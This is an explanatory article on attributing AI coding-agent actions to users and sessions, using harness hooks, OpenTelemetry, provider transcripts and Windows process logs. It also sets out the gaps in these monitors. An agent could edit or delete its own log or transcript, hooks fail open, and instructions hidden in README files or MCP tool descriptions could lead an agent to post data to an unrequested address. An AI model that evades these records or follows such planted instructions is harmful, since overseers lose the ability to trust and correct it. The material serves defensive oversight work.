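A separate account can show that an agent ran a command, but not which conversation it came from. To connect pwsh.exe on WS-042 with Alice's request, an investigator needs a record from the harness, which receives every tool call as part of a session, or from the model's provider.

A company can log every tool call with a hook, which is a program that the harness runs at set points, for example before each shell command. Some harnesses can also use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting events and measurements from software to a collector, usually a server that the company runs. Some harnesses save transcripts of their sessions on the workstation, and some providers keep transcripts on their own servers.

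### Elastic's hooks for Cursor

Elastic monitors its developers' use of Cursor with a script of about 280 lines. A configuration file, hooks.json, lists the events that trigger the script, including the start and end of a session, each shell command, each call to an MCP server, and each file the agent reads or edits. Cursor passes the script a description of each event, and the script adds one line to a log file in the user's home folder. Software that Elastic already had on every machine then copies the line to a central database.

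For a shell command, the line contains the time, user, machine, model, session ID and full command. It also shows whether the agent was running in Cursor's editor or its command-line version. Elastic's sample line has no process ID.

Cursor waits for the script's response before it runs a command, and the response can allow the command, deny it or have Cursor ask the user. Elastic's script always allows the command before it writes anything, so that a logging fault can't delay a developer. A `beforeShellExecution` entry is therefore evidence that the agent was about to run a command, and the matching `afterShellExecution` entry is better evidence that the command ran.

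Elastic collected 13 million events from nearly 900 users after its rollout in May 2026. The post's title describes these events as tool calls, but one shell command can produce three events (before it runs, after it runs, and when the tool reports success), so the number of calls must be lower.

Elastic's staff were surprised to find four file reads for every shell command. This ratio also means that process records miss much of what an agent does, because a harness can open a file without starting another program, and Windows then logs no new-process event (event 4688). The hooks also revealed more than 300 different MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users. Elastic's earlier list included only the servers that people remembered to mention.

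The log can miss actions without any visible error. If the hook crashes before it responds, Cursor by default carries out the action anyway, and the log has no entry for it. A company can set `failClosed` to block the action instead, but that wouldn't help if Elastic's script had already allowed the action and then failed to write the log entry.

Two faults during Elastic's rollout show how long such a gap could last. Cursor splits a hook script's path at spaces, so a script in a folder such as "Application Support" never runs. Cursor also reads hooks.json only when it starts. Elastic's deployment software reported success on every machine, but no events arrived because nobody had restarted Cursor. An investigator should check for events from a machine before assuming that its hooks were working.

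On macOS, the log file's owner can also change it before the central copy exists, even without removing the hook. An agent running under Alice's account could do the same. Elastic treats a machine that is active but sends no events as a warning sign, and recommends comparing the events with an independent inventory of installed agents. This comparison would reveal that someone had turned off the hook, but not that they had deleted a single line.

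Elastic left prompts, responses and file contents out of the log, which made the system easier to explain to its developers. The log can therefore show that the agent read a README file and then ran a command, but not whether the instruction to run it came from Alice or from the README.

### OpenTelemetry from Claude Code and Cowork

Claude Code can export its own events, so a company doesn't have to write a script to collect them. Export is off by default, but administrators can turn it on for all users through managed settings. Of the events Anthropic documents, the two most important for attribution are `tool_decision`, which Claude Code sends when it or the user accepts or rejects a tool call, and `tool_result`, which it sends when the tool finishes. Both contain a session ID, a tool call ID and a prompt ID, which links everything the agent did in response to one prompt.

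By default, the events include a prompt's length and a tool's name but omit the text an investigator most needs, which is the prompt itself and the command. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds commands and other tool inputs, and `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1` adds prompts. A company that wants to match tool calls to process records should turn on tool details, since otherwise it has little besides timestamps to match on. The added text can contain passwords and customer data, so the collector needs protection.

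The `tool_decision` event helps establish whether Alice approved a command. The source `user_temporary` means she chose "Yes" when Claude Code asked her. The source `config` usually means Claude Code applied a rule or the current mode instead of asking her, although the event doesn't record which. `config` also covers commands that match a permission she gave earlier. The prompt event needs more caution because Claude Code also sends it for turns it starts on its own.

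If the user signed in with a Claude account, the events contain her email address. If she used an API key or a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, they contain only a session ID and an identifier for the installation, so the company has to add her name through the `OTEL_RESOURCE_ATTRIBUTES` setting, which can also add the machine's name. Administrators should also set `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` in managed settings, because otherwise a project's settings file can turn off the log export.

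Claude Cowork has its own OpenTelemetry export on Team and Enterprise plans. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* states, "No data flows by default"; an administrator has to enter the collector's address first. The export settings don't cover Claude Code sessions in the same desktop application.

Once configured, current versions of Cowork send details such as the tool's name, how long it ran, whether it succeeded and whether the user approved it. They also send the paths of connected folders and, for ordinary Claude accounts, the user's email address. They leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless the company sets a device policy called `otlpContentCapture`, though some older versions send them when the policy isn't set. According to Anthropic, every event also includes `process.owner`, the user's login name on the computer, which is easier to match with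 an account name such as CONTOSO\alice than an email address is.

### OpenTelemetry from Codex and GitHub Copilot

Codex exports similar events. *Codex CLI Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists `codex.tool_decision` and `codex.tool_result`, both with a conversation ID. The result event includes an excerpt of the command's output. Codex leaves out prompt text by default.

GitHub Copilot's data omits prompts, responses and tool arguments by default, according to GitHub, but users can choose to include them. Since July 2026, administrators can make that choice for everyone. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026) explains that administrators can also set the collector's address, and that their values override a developer's own. These controls apply to Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code and to Copilot CLI.

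### Transcripts on the workstation and at the provider

Claude Code's transcripts, stored in `.claude/projects` in the user's home folder, are the fullest record on the machine. Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, though administrators can change this period with `cleanupPeriodDays`. Alice or her agent could edit or delete a transcript sooner, so an investigator should copy the folder early.

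Anthropic's Compliance API gives a company access to transcripts on Anthropic's servers. Until 2026, it returned employees' chats with Claude but not their Cowork or Claude Code sessions, so a company that relied on it for audits had no record of what Cowork had done. Anthropic then added both products in beta and acknowledged that this closed a gap (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). Its current list no longer labels them as beta (*Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*).

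The transcripts are available only on Claude Enterprise plans, and Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API* excludes public-sector organisations. Customers of the Claude Platform, the service for developers, can use the API to retrieve administrative events but not conversations. A company on a Team plan can therefore export Cowork's events but can't retrieve its transcripts through the API.

Some sessions are missing even on an Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* excludes Claude Code sessions that use an API key from the Claude Console, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. It also excludes Claude Code sessions in the cloud, and local sessions under an agreement that Anthropic will retain no data. If Alice signed in with her Enterprise account in the morning and used an API key in the afternoon, the API would return only the morning's session.

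The organisation's Primary Owner, its most senior administrator, has to turn the API on. Anthropic captures transcripts of sessions on users' machines only while the API is on, so enabling it after an incident won't recover the transcript of that session. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for six years by default, or for a period the organisation sets. For organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health data, the limit is 30 days.

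Anthropic builds the transcripts from requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the workstation. Alice and her agent therefore can't reach the transcripts, but the transcripts contain only what the harness sent and the model returned. If a script deleted a file and printed nothing, the transcript would show the command that started the script but not the deletion. The transcripts don't identify the machine either.

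An investigator can also attribute a message to the wrong author. The transcript labels project instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, as user content, and doesn't distinguish the text of skills (packaged instructions for particular tasks) from what the user typed. If a colleague of Alice's had written "post all results to reports.example.com" in CLAUDE.md, it could look like Alice's own request in the transcript. The investigator should compare each message with the project's files before attributing it to Alice.

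OpenAI's *Governance* describes a similar service for Codex, a Compliance API that exports detailed activity logs for audits and investigations. In December 2025, OpenAI made it part of a larger Compliance Logs Platform, which added Codex usage logs and supplies data in immutable files. Coverage also depends on the account. On its own machines, OpenAI requires employees to sign in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which makes their activity available on the platform. Copilot's managed OpenTelemetry export serves much the same purpose, but the employer has to collect and store the data itself.

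### Matching a tool call to a process

Suppose agent.exe has a hook like Elastic's. The table shows a constructed entry for the tool call that ran Alice's tests and, for each value, the field in event 4688 that an investigator would compare it with.

| Field in the tool-call entry | Value in the constructed example | Field to compare in event 4688 |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 2026-10-05T09:14:06Z | TimeCreated |
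| host | WS-042 | Computer |
| user | alice | SubjectUserName |
| session_id | b41e… (shortened) | None |
| hook_event_name | beforeShellExecution | None |
| tool_name | Shell | None |
| command | `.\test-and-post.ps1` | CommandLine |

The investigator searches WS-042 for processes that Alice's account started in the few seconds after 09:14:06, and keeps those whose command line contains `test-and-post.ps1`. The one remaining entry shows that agent.exe started pwsh.exe at 09:14:07. With both records, she can attribute process 12048 to session b41e, which she couldn't do from either alone.

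She searches for part of the command because the harness may add to it. Here, agent.exe put `pwsh.exe -NoProfile -File` in front of the script's name, so a search for an identical command line would find nothing.

Holmwood (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this kind of match with a real agent. He had Claude Code run one command on Windows while he recorded its network traffic, its OpenTelemetry events and every process that started. Windows recorded the launch of pwsh.exe and then cmd.exe. The pwsh.exe command line contained the model's command in the middle of several lines of PowerShell that Claude Code had added. The cmd.exe command line lacked the end of the model's command, which saved the output to a file, because PowerShell had handled that part itself.

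The times in Holmwood's records agree closely. Claude Code's result event is timed at 23.642 seconds past the minute and gives a duration of 373 milliseconds, so the tool call began at about 23.269. Windows recorded the start of pwsh.exe 15 milliseconds later, at 23.284. An investigator who has only the result event can estimate the start time by subtracting the duration. Without this step, a search around the event's own time would miss the process if a test run had lasted ten minutes.

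Even so, nothing in the process record identified the tool call. Although the session had made only one tool call, Holmwood relied on a unique marker he had put in the command to find it among roughly 900 process events. Investigators of real incidents won't have such a marker.

### When the same command runs twice

A coding agent may run the same tests dozens of times in a day. If the runs are minutes apart, timestamps are enough to match each tool call to its process. Matching them by order is less reliable, because one missing entry would make every later pair wrong.

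Parallel sessions are harder to separate. If Alice has two agent sessions open in the same project and both run test-and-post.ps1 at 09:14:06, the host, user, time and command all match, so the investigator can't tell which process belongs to which session.

Other commands may show which session started the test run if each session has its own agent.exe process. For example, if only session b41e ran `git diff` that morning, and process 6700 started git.exe at the same moment, session b41e probably belongs to process 6700. The investigator can then attribute the test run that 6700 started to session b41e. If one process hosts both sessions, this method fails, and she should report both sessions as possible sources.

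Most of this work would be unnecessary if the tool-call entry included a process ID. Neither Elastic's sample entry nor Anthropic's list of fields for tool results includes one. Microsoft Defender links an agent's session to a process tree, but only in alerts about malicious activity. A company that writes its own hook could add the process ID of the program that started the hook. This would identify the harness, directly or through an intermediate shell, so the company could distinguish two sessions that run in different processes.

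Claude Code's tracing feature, which is in beta, comes closer to providing a shared identifier. When tracing is on, Claude Code gives each Bash or PowerShell process an environment variable, `TRACEPARENT`, that identifies its tool call. The Windows process records omit environment variables, but a company that saved Endpoint Security events from its Macs could probably use `TRACEPARENT` to match a command to its tool call exactly, without comparing times.

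### Whether an agent's own log can be trusted

Security Risk Advisors' case for independent EDR records suggests an objection to everything above: an agent's log is the agent's own account of what it did, so an employer shouldn't use it to clear or blame anyone.

The comparison is partly misleading, because the harness writes the log, not the model. The harness records the tool calls it receives, so if the model later tells Alice that it only ran the tests, the log still contains the hook's entry for the posting command. But the agent's commands may be able to edit a log stored under Alice's account, and an altered harness could write false entries from the start. Holmwood showed that someone with full control of a machine can make Claude Code's telemetry differ from what ran.

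Even a truthful entry doesn't record what was executed. Holmwood points out that Claude Code's result event contains the command the model supplied, not the longer one Claude Code passed to PowerShell.

The usual reply to this objection, that the operating system's log can check the agent's, holds for only part of the record. Event 4688 can confirm that agent.exe started PowerShell at 09:14:07 with the script's name in the command line, but not which session the command came from, what Alice had asked for or whether she approved it. Those are the facts an investigator needs the agent's log for, so the objection still applies to them.

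A transcript held by the provider is a better check on those facts. If the model runs on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic's copy of a tool call comes from the model's response and doesn't depend on a file on WS-042. The command results in the transcript come from the workstation, so they are only as reliable as the harness. Anthropic also marks any earlier model message that the harness supplied and that Anthropic couldn't match to a response it had captured. However, the provider's transcript can't show whether Alice pressed "Yes". If a disciplinary case depends on her approval, the harness's record may be the only evidence of it, and the employer should say so.

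Holmwood likewise concludes that companies need both kinds of record. Having both helps only if the investigator knows how to interpret a disagreement.

### What a mismatch means

A process without a tool-call entry may be harmless. In one of Holmwood's runs, Claude Code on its own started 26 processes that didn't appear in its tool records, including several Git commands and a check for other editors and agents. Programs that a logged command starts also have no entries of their own. If `npm test` starts 50 processes, the investigator should expect only the entry for `npm test`.

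If neither explanation fits, the hook may have failed or someone may have removed the entry. If the hook's process record (event 4688) shows that agent.exe started it at 09:14:06 but the log has no line for that time, either the script failed to write the line or someone deleted it. If the hook never started, the investigator should check its configuration and whether anyone has restarted the agent since installing the hook.

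A tool-call entry with no matching process can also have an ordinary cause. Many tools, such as those that read or edit files inside the harness, don't start a program. A command may run in a shell that is already open, and an MCP server may do its work on another machine. The user may also have rejected the call after the hook logged it, which a `tool_decision` event would show. Process auditing may have been off, or Windows may have overwritten the process entry. The investigator has to exclude these causes before the missing process suggests that the tool call never ran or that the tool-call entry is false.

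Sometimes the tool call and the process record contain different commands. If the only difference is text that the harness always adds, the records still match. PowerShell can also replace a variable with its value before it starts another program, so the tool call may contain `$settings.Url` where the process record contains the address. A different script name or destination is more serious, and the investigator should preserve agent.exe and check its signature. The process record is then better evidence of what ran on WS-042, and the provider's transcript of what the model requested.

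## Actions that leave no clear record, and records that are lost

A tool call may have no matching process record because the action never started a process on the workstation. The first four actions below, which are invented examples, are of this kind. The last action has a process record, but the record doesn't show why the agent acted.

| Action | What Windows can log | Record that could fill the gap |
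|---|---|---|
| agent.exe rewrites test-and-post.ps1 itself | Event 4663, if file auditing covers the script | Hook entry or transcript |
| An agent changes a price in a Word document by clicking and typing | Word's own process and file activity | The harness's record of its clicks and keystrokes |
| Claude Cowork runs tests in its virtual machine | Activity by the program that hosts the virtual machine | Cowork's exported events or transcript |
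| Cowork emails a customer through a connector | At most a connection to Anthropic | The mail service's audit log |
| agent.exe posts the result to an address that Alice never gave | The same entries as for a post she requested | Transcript, in part |

### File edits inside the harness

Suppose at 09:13 the model outputs a request to change test-and-post.ps1, and agent.exe writes the new text to disk. No program starts, so Windows writes no event 4688.

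Windows can record the edit as event 4663, but only if an administrator sets up file auditing in two places. The audit policy must include the File System subcategory, whose parent category is set to "No auditing" by default, according to Microsoft's *Audit object access*. The file or its folder also needs a system access control list (SACL), which specifies the accounts and kinds of access that Windows should record. According to Microsoft's *Audit File System*, the SACLs that come with Windows produce no events, so enabling the policy alone does not produce any.

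With both in place, the constructed entry would include these values. The field names come from Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object*.

| Field | Value in the constructed example |
|---|---|
| TimeCreated | 2026-10-05 09:13:21 UTC |
| SubjectUserName, SubjectLogonId | alice, 0x5f3a1 |
| ObjectName | C:\src\billing\test-and-post.ps1 |
| AccessList, AccessMask | %%4417 (write data), 0x2 |
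| ProcessId | 0x1a2c |
| ProcessName | C:\Program Files\Agent\agent.exe |

This is strong evidence because the process is the harness itself, so there is no lineage to follow, but the entry doesn't contain the text that agent.exe wrote. Event 4663 records only successful access, so a refused attempt would appear as event 4656, if at all. Event 4660 records a deletion but doesn't include the deleted file's name, so Netwrix, which sells auditing software, advises finding the name in the related 4656 entry.

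File auditing can produce many log entries. In an example from Netwrix, a search returned 230 events, nearly half of them for short-lived temporary files. A coding agent that installs packages or rebuilds a project could produce thousands of events in a few minutes. Microsoft advises companies to plan how they will use the data before they turn on file auditing, and warns that unnecessary SACLs overload the log.

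On project folders, it makes sense to audit writes and deletions but not reads, since agents read so many files. On a folder of customer records, it makes sense to audit reads too, because reading the files may itself be the harm and few programs should be opening them.

An agent's own records can fill the gap with less overhead. Elastic's hook for file edits logs the path but not the contents. Anthropic's transcripts can contain the new text because it is part of the tool call, but the Compliance API cuts each tool input to 10,000 bytes by default. According to Anthropic, a reviewer can request up to about 1 MiB, and should do so for any long file.

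### Screen control

Some agents look at screenshots, then click and type in the user's applications. Suppose an agent changes a price in a contract that Alice has open in Word. The acting process is WINWORD.EXE, which Alice started from the desktop that morning. If file auditing covers the contract, event 4663 shows Word saving it under her account. Windows doesn't record where the keystrokes came from, so the entry would look the same if she had typed the price herself.

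Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Cowork first looks for a connector (an integration with a service such as Gmail), then tries a browser, and controls the screen only if neither works. It asks the user for permission before working in each application. But a link it clicks in an email program may open in Chrome even if the user hasn't approved Chrome, so the list of approved applications doesn't cover everything the agent might affect.

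Evidence that Alice was at her desk doesn't show who edited the contract either. On macOS 15 and later, Cowork normally works in background windows and leaves the pointer and keyboard to the user, so she could be writing an email while it edits the contract.

The harness's record of its clicks would help, but the employer may have no copy. Anthropic offers screen control on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans but not on Team or Enterprise, so if Cowork controls the screen of a work computer, it is probably running under an employee's personal subscription. The agent's records are then on that computer or, for a cloud session, in the employee's Claude account. The employer cannot get them through Cowork's event export, which requires a Team or Enterprise plan, or through the Compliance API, which requires Enterprise.

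Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) recommends blocking personal accounts with tenant restrictions. A company's network proxy adds a list of permitted organisations to every request to Anthropic, which then refuses accounts from outside those organisations. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to add the list, and companies on Team plans can't use the feature.

Transcripts of visual work are also incomplete. The Compliance API covers Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, but replaces every image with a placeholder, so a reviewer may see that the agent clicked but not the page it clicked on.

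### Virtual machines and Windows Subsystem for Linux

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The Windows logs on the real computer don't record the programs that run inside the virtual machine.

The operating system's logs may cover only part of a Cowork session. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, a session on the user's computer runs shell commands and generated code in a Linux virtual machine, but reads and edits files, fetches web pages and runs local MCP servers directly on Windows or macOS. If Alice asks Cowork to fix a script and test it, Windows can record the edit but not the test run. An investigator who finds only the edit might wrongly conclude that Cowork ran no commands.

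EDR software has the same gap, and Anthropic says it deliberately isolated the virtual machine from such tools. At most, Defender may show activity by vmwp.exe, the Windows program that hosts virtual machines. SRA gives partial credit for this activity in its scores, although the activity shows only that a virtual machine was busy.

Anthropic runs most new Cowork sessions on its own servers by default, not on the workstation, and keeps local sessions for existing desktop installations. Harmonic Security dates the change to July 2026 and says cloud sessions are off by default for Enterprise customers, so an investigator should check the organisation's settings. A cloud session can still reach Alice's computer through the Claude Desktop app. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* lists local files, local MCP servers, Chrome and screen control among the things that need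 the app. Windows could therefore record the app opening a spreadsheet, while the code that analysed it ran on Anthropic's servers.

To see which commands ran in a local session, the company needs either the transcript or Cowork's exported events with tool details turned on. The Compliance API lists local and cloud sessions separately, so a search of one list will miss sessions in the other. Anthropic's audit log export contains no Cowork events, according to Harmonic Security.

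With Windows Subsystem for Linux, what Windows records depends on where the harness runs. If agent.exe runs on Windows and starts `wsl.exe npm test`, event 4688 can contain that command line. If Alice runs the agent inside the Linux system, Windows may record only that she opened the Linux system. SRA recommends collecting telemetry from inside the Linux system, which an administrator has to enable separately.

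### Remote tools and cloud services

Suppose Alice asks Cowork to email the test result to a customer through a Microsoft 365 connector. Anthropic's servers contact the mail service, using the permission she gave when setting up the connector. WS-042 never connects to the mail service, so its network records show at most the Claude app's connection to Anthropic. The message still appears in Alice's sent mail under her name.

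The mail service's audit log is the best record of what happened. Many services log the account, application and network address behind a request. An unfamiliar application at an address outside the company would distinguish the connector from Outlook on Alice's computer. These logs have their own retention periods, so the company should request them early.

Some harnesses call a remote MCP server directly. Windows can then record a connection from agent.exe to that server, but the traffic is encrypted, and nothing on the workstation shows what the server did next. If the server deletes a customer record in a sales system, that system may log the deletion under Alice's account or the server's own account. Elastic's hooks log the names of the MCP server and the tool, so an investigator can work out whose logs to request.

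### The gap of intent

No operating-system log shows whether an action came from the user's request, a hidden instruction in a document or the model's own choice. The agent's hooks don't show this either if they leave out prompts. Elastic argues that responders ultimately need to know the actions more than the intent. That is true for containing an incident, but not for deciding whether the user did anything wrong.

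A transcript is the best available evidence, but it may lack the decisive text. Anthropic's transcripts omit the model's reasoning, the system prompt (the standing instructions the harness sends) and tool definitions. A malicious MCP server can therefore put an instruction in a tool's description, where the model would read it without a reviewer seeing it in the transcript. Transcripts also omit text in images and PDFs, and an instruction far down a long file may fall after the default cutoff of 10,000 bytes.

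Even a complete transcript shows only what the model received before it acted. If both Alice's message and a README file mention reports.example.com, the order of the text doesn't show which one the model followed. An agent asked to explain its action generates new text, which may be plausible but wrong. An investigator can repeat the session on a test machine with and without the README file. If the agent regularly posts the result when the file is present but never does in ten attempts without it, the file probably mattered. However, the model may have changed since the incident, and its responses vary from run to run.

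A report can often describe the evidence without claiming to know the cause. For example, other people can check the statement "The address appears in README.md, which the agent read before the post, and in none of Alice's messages."

### How long the Security log lasts

The Windows Security log has a default maximum size of 20 MB, according to Tenable's *Specify the maximum log file size (KB)*. Once it is full, Windows normally overwrites the oldest entries. The estimates below assume 1 KB per entry, so the default log would hold about 20,000 entries. Real entries vary in size, and long command lines make them larger.

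| Entries per minute | 20 MB log lasts | 1 GB log lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34 hours | 73 days |
| 100 | 3.4 hours | 7 days |
| 500 | 41 minutes | 35 hours |

A machine that records only sign-ins and process starts might average fewer than ten entries a minute. Auditing connections and files as well could raise that to hundreds while an agent is working.

The US Defense Department requires the log to hold at least a week of records unless the machine sends them directly to an audit server. STIG Viewer's *The security event log size must be configured* (2026) reproduces the rule and gives 5 GB as an example of a typical week's records. At that rate, the default log would hold about 40 minutes of records. The example's hexadecimal value, 0x49960800, is wrong and would allow the log to grow to more than 1 TB. The rule intends 5,120,000 KB, which is 0x4E2000.

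This limit applies only to the Security log. The PowerShell and Sysmon logs have their own, so a process's record may survive after its script's text is gone. An investigator should check the date of each log's oldest entry before concluding that something didn't happen, and should export the logs before the machine overwrites more of them.

Windows can also stop recording when a log is full, which keeps the old entries but loses new ones. Older Microsoft guidance warns that this happens unless the log's retention method allows overwriting.

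### Settings that never applied or came too late

A policy set in a management console may not be in force on a workstation, because the machine was offline or another policy overrode the setting. The command `auditpol.exe /get /category:*` shows the audit policy currently in force on a machine. For an incident last month, log entries of the same kind from around that time are better evidence. If WS-042 recorded hundreds of process starts on the morning of the incident, process auditing was on.

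Agent logging has similar gaps. Elastic's Linux workstations had no device management, so the company distributed its hooks through Cursor's own console. That method reaches only people signed in to Elastic's Cursor account, so an employee who uses a personal login produces no records. Cowork reads its export settings when a session starts, so a running session keeps the old ones. The setting that controls its text content takes effect only after Claude Desktop restarts, and Anthropic warns that the app treats an empty value as unset.

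Companies often turn on logging only after an incident, and doing so doesn't recover the earlier records. Anthropic's transcripts can also mislead a reviewer if a session was already running when the company enabled the Compliance API. The session's listed start is then the first request that Anthropic captured, so a conversation that began at 08:50 might appear to have begun at 11:30.

A session's listed start can also move later as records expire. Anthropic applies its retention period to each captured request, so the earliest requests in a long session may expire first. A company that keeps transcripts for only 30 days could lose the start of a session and still have the rest.

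### Clocks that disagree

The provider's transcript uses the provider's clock, while event 4688 uses the workstation's. If WS-042's clock were 90 seconds slow, the start of PowerShell at 09:14:07 would appear as 09:12:37, before the model had requested it. Windows sign-ins in a company domain still work by default with a difference of up to five minutes, so a clock can be wrong by that much without anyone noticing. A hook on the same machine would have the same error, so its entries would still match event 4688.

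An investigator can estimate the clock error by comparing the times of several distinctive commands that appear in both records. If the process record is always about 90 seconds earlier than the tool call, the clock is the likely cause. If the difference varies, it is more likely to come from delays in running the commands. Event 4616 records changes to the Windows clock, including the old and new times.

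Timestamps may also refer to different steps. In Anthropic's sample transcript, the user's request and the model's reply have identical timestamps, which suggests that both give the time of the captured request, not of the tool call. If so, a process could start many seconds after the recorded time even if both clocks were right. Cowork's exported events contain a sequence number, but it restarts when a paused session resumes. Analysts should therefore sort by time first and use the number only to order events with the same time.

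### Sending copies to a central server

Any process with administrator rights can alter or clear the logs on its own machine, so companies send copies to a central system. Those copies also survive if the local logs are overwritten or the laptop is lost.

Windows has a built-in feature, Windows Event Forwarding, that sends copies of events from each workstation to a collector server. An administrator creates a subscription that lists the events to send. Microsoft's *Use Windows Event Forwarding to help with intrusion detection* describes two subscriptions. The baseline subscription covers every machine, and the suspect subscription collects more events from machines that an administrator adds to it. An administrator could add WS-042, for example, after a complaint about the transfer.

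For attribution, events 4688 and 4624 belong in the baseline, along with Sysmon's event 1 where it is available. Connection events are high in volume, so many companies could leave them to the suspect subscription, but then they won't have a central copy of the first suspicious connection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows event logging and forwarding* also aims to balance collecting important events with managing the amount of data.

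Forwarding doesn't turn on logging, so if process auditing is off, there are no 4688 entries to send. Subscriptions have to name the PowerShell 7 log because it is separate from the log for version 5.1. Text files such as hook logs, PowerShell transcripts and the Windows Firewall log need a different collector.

A laptop away from the company network keeps its events until it can reach the collector. If Alice works offline for two days, a 20 MB log may overwrite Monday's entries before the laptop sends them. Windows gives each entry in a log a record number that normally rises by one, so a jump in the numbers can reveal the loss. This works only if the subscription covers the whole log, because a subscription that selects certain events will have jumps even when no entries are lost.

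### Passwords, privacy and access

More detailed logs contain more secrets, and forwarding them exposes any passwords in command lines to everyone who can search the central copy. Agents may increase this exposure, because a model can put an access key it found in a settings file directly into a command. Script block logging can also capture credentials, which an intruder who takes over the machine could use to reach other machines.

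Protected Event Logging reduces this risk for scripts. The administrator distributes a certificate containing a public key, and PowerShell uses the key to encrypt the sensitive content of its events, which only the matching private key can decrypt. Microsoft recommends the feature whenever script block logging is used for more than diagnosis, and advises keeping the private key off the machines that write the logs.

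On the collector, an analyst decrypts the events with the command `Unprotect-CmsMessage`. Microsoft's example in the version 7 documentation reads the PowerShell 5.1 log, so for pwsh.exe the analyst has to substitute PowerShellCore/Operational. Analysts can't search the scripts for a word until they decrypt the events, and they can't recover the text if the private key is lost. This encryption works only with programs that support it. Windows writes the command lines in event 4688 in plain text, so it is safest to keep passwords out of them.

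Logs of an agent's activity can also show how its user works, such as when Alice started her day, which files she needed help with and how often her tests failed. Prompts are more sensitive, since people ask agents about their health, their pay and their managers. Even without prompts, Cowork's events include the paths of connected folders, and a folder name such as "Disciplinary appeal" could reveal that Alice is involved in a disciplinary case. Anthropic's content setting doesn't remove these paths, so her company has to filter them out at its collector.

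Before rolling out the logging, Elastic published an internal page telling its developers what it would collect, why, and who could search it. It reports no objection to the idea itself. Involving employees is also a legal matter in some countries. German works councils, for example, have a legal say in technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour.

Elastic also hides the agent fields from its general security staff, and only the small team that runs the system has full access. A company that does collect prompts could go further by keeping them in a separate store and releasing only the sessions that a named investigation needs. The restrictions should also cover agents, because if an analyst with access to every employee's prompts runs an agent under her own account, the agent can normally read them too.
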